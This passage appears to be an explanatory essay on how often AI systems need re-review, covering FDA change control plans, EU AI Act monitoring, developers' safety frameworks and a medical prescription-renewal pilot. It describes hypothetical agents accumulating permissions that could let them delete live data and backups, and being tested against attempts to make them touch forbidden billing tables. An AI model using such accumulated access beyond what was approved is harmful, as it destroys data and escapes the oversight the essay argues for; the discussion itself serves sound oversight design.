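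The Act also requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This can reveal problems caused by a change in users or data, even if the software hasn't changed. The Act doesn't set how often providers must examine the data, but they generally have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

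The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This would be a heavy burden for companies that update their AI software every few months. Since December 2022, US law has let companies include a predetermined change control plan in their device submission. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

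In a plan, the company lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one and the result each must achieve, and assesses the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make a listed change that passes its test without asking again. A change that isn't on the list falls under the ordinary rule, and one that fails its test can't go ahead under the plan.

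The FDA's approach is easier for a firm with an AI agent to copy, because people agree on the test and the pass mark before there is pressure to release the update. The example firm could specify that the agent may move to a new version of the same model if it passes at least 87 of its 100 nightly tasks and never touches the billing tables in 20 trials designed to get it to do so. A new tool, access to new data or a model from another supplier would always require a re-review. However, the firm can list only changes it expects, and a supplier may alter a model without announcing it.

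### Small changes that add up

A threshold for large changes can let through any number of small ones. Suppose the firm requires a re-review whenever an update makes the agent pass at least three fewer of the nightly tasks. The agent passes 90 tasks at first, and each of ten updates reduces that number by one. No update triggers a re-review, but the agent ends up passing only 80.

The simple remedy is to compare each new version with the last one people reviewed, instead of the version just before it. The third update would then trigger a review. The FDA takes this approach in its general guidance on device changes, and tells companies to consider changes together as well as one at a time.

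Permissions can accumulate in the same way. Giving the agent access to a test database, then a backup, then a password store may look harmless at each step, but together these permissions could let it delete live data and every copy. Scores on test tasks wouldn't reveal this. The firm needs to list all the agent's current permissions at each re-review and ask whether anyone would approve the whole list today.

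An expiry date prompts a review even when no change has been large enough to trigger one. Nolla's permission lasts 12 months from the day its service becomes available, and Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to another 12 months. A year is too long for an agent whose model changes every few months.

### How AI developers time their own assessments

The companies that build the most capable models must also decide when to test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons. In their published frameworks, the timing depends on a mix of dates, improvements in capability and changes in deployment.

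Anthropic used to decide when to assess its models mainly by how much their capabilities had grown. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had received four times as much effective compute as the last one assessed. Effective compute measures training compute but also counts improvements in training methods. The policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better techniques. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

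In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. The September 2025 version sets no fixed intervals. It calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released outside the company, and another for any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

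OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 focuses mainly on deployment. It covers new frontier models before release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what its systems can do. It also covers an existing model if the earlier assessment is out of date because of a significant change in how people can use the model, such as the release of its weights (the numbers that define it).

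Numerical triggers are easier for outsiders to check, but they can measure the wrong thing. Better tools may make a model much more dangerous with almost no additional training. Words such as "material" and "significant" can cover this, but they let the company decide whether its own product needs another test, often just when it wants to release it. A fixed date is cruder but much harder to dispute. The most sensible rule is probably to reassess at a release, after a substantial change or after a fixed number of months, whichever comes first.

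Outside audits could help if the auditors return often enough. In December 2026 Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline determines how often the auditors must return.

A customer can't rely on the developer's schedule in any case, because the developer assesses the model and can't know that the example firm gave its agent access to the live customer database last week. Only the firm can treat that change as a reason for review.

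### The dispute over earned autonomy

One argument for loosening review as a system's record grows is that it saves reviewers' time. If a renewal takes three minutes to check, checking 1,000 a month takes 50 hours, while checking 5–10% of them takes two and a half to five hours. The physician can spend the time saved with patients, which matters in a state with a shortage of doctors. Permanent full review would also bring approval fatigue, so it could look safer than light review without being much safer.

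In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair reason, but it will no longer apply when the first stage ends. The American College of Physicians specifically opposes the later step of letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

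A broader objection is that people tend to give a system harder work as they come to trust it. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that once it has shown the system is safe, it hopes to add more drugs to its list, including diabetes drugs and possibly injectables, which it had left out as a precaution. But a good record with blood pressure tablets is only weak evidence that the system would handle injections safely. If the list grew while physicians were checking 5–10% of cases, the AI would begin its riskiest work when physicians were reviewing the smallest share of its decisions.

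The same thing can happen with the example firm's agent. Suppose it begins by editing code under version control and makes ten bad changes a month, each costing $50 to repair. After three months the firm is pleased, so it halves its audits and lets the agent work on the live systems. The agent now makes only five bad changes a month, but one costs $10,000 and the other four cost $50 each, so the monthly harm rises from $500 to $10,200.

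This is a strong objection to reducing an agent's review and widening its permissions at the same time. It is much weaker against lighter review of the same work, where the agent's record is directly relevant. A firm can make the two decisions separately. If the agent edits code well, the firm can audit fewer of its edits. When the agent gets access to the live systems, a person should approve its actions there from the first one, however good its record with code.

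Longer tasks need the same caution. Completing 500 ten-minute tasks without a fault is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in the eighth hour of a single task, when it may have lost some of its instructions. The firm could lengthen tasks in steps, for example from ten minutes to an hour and then to a day, and review the later part of the first few dozen tasks at each new length.
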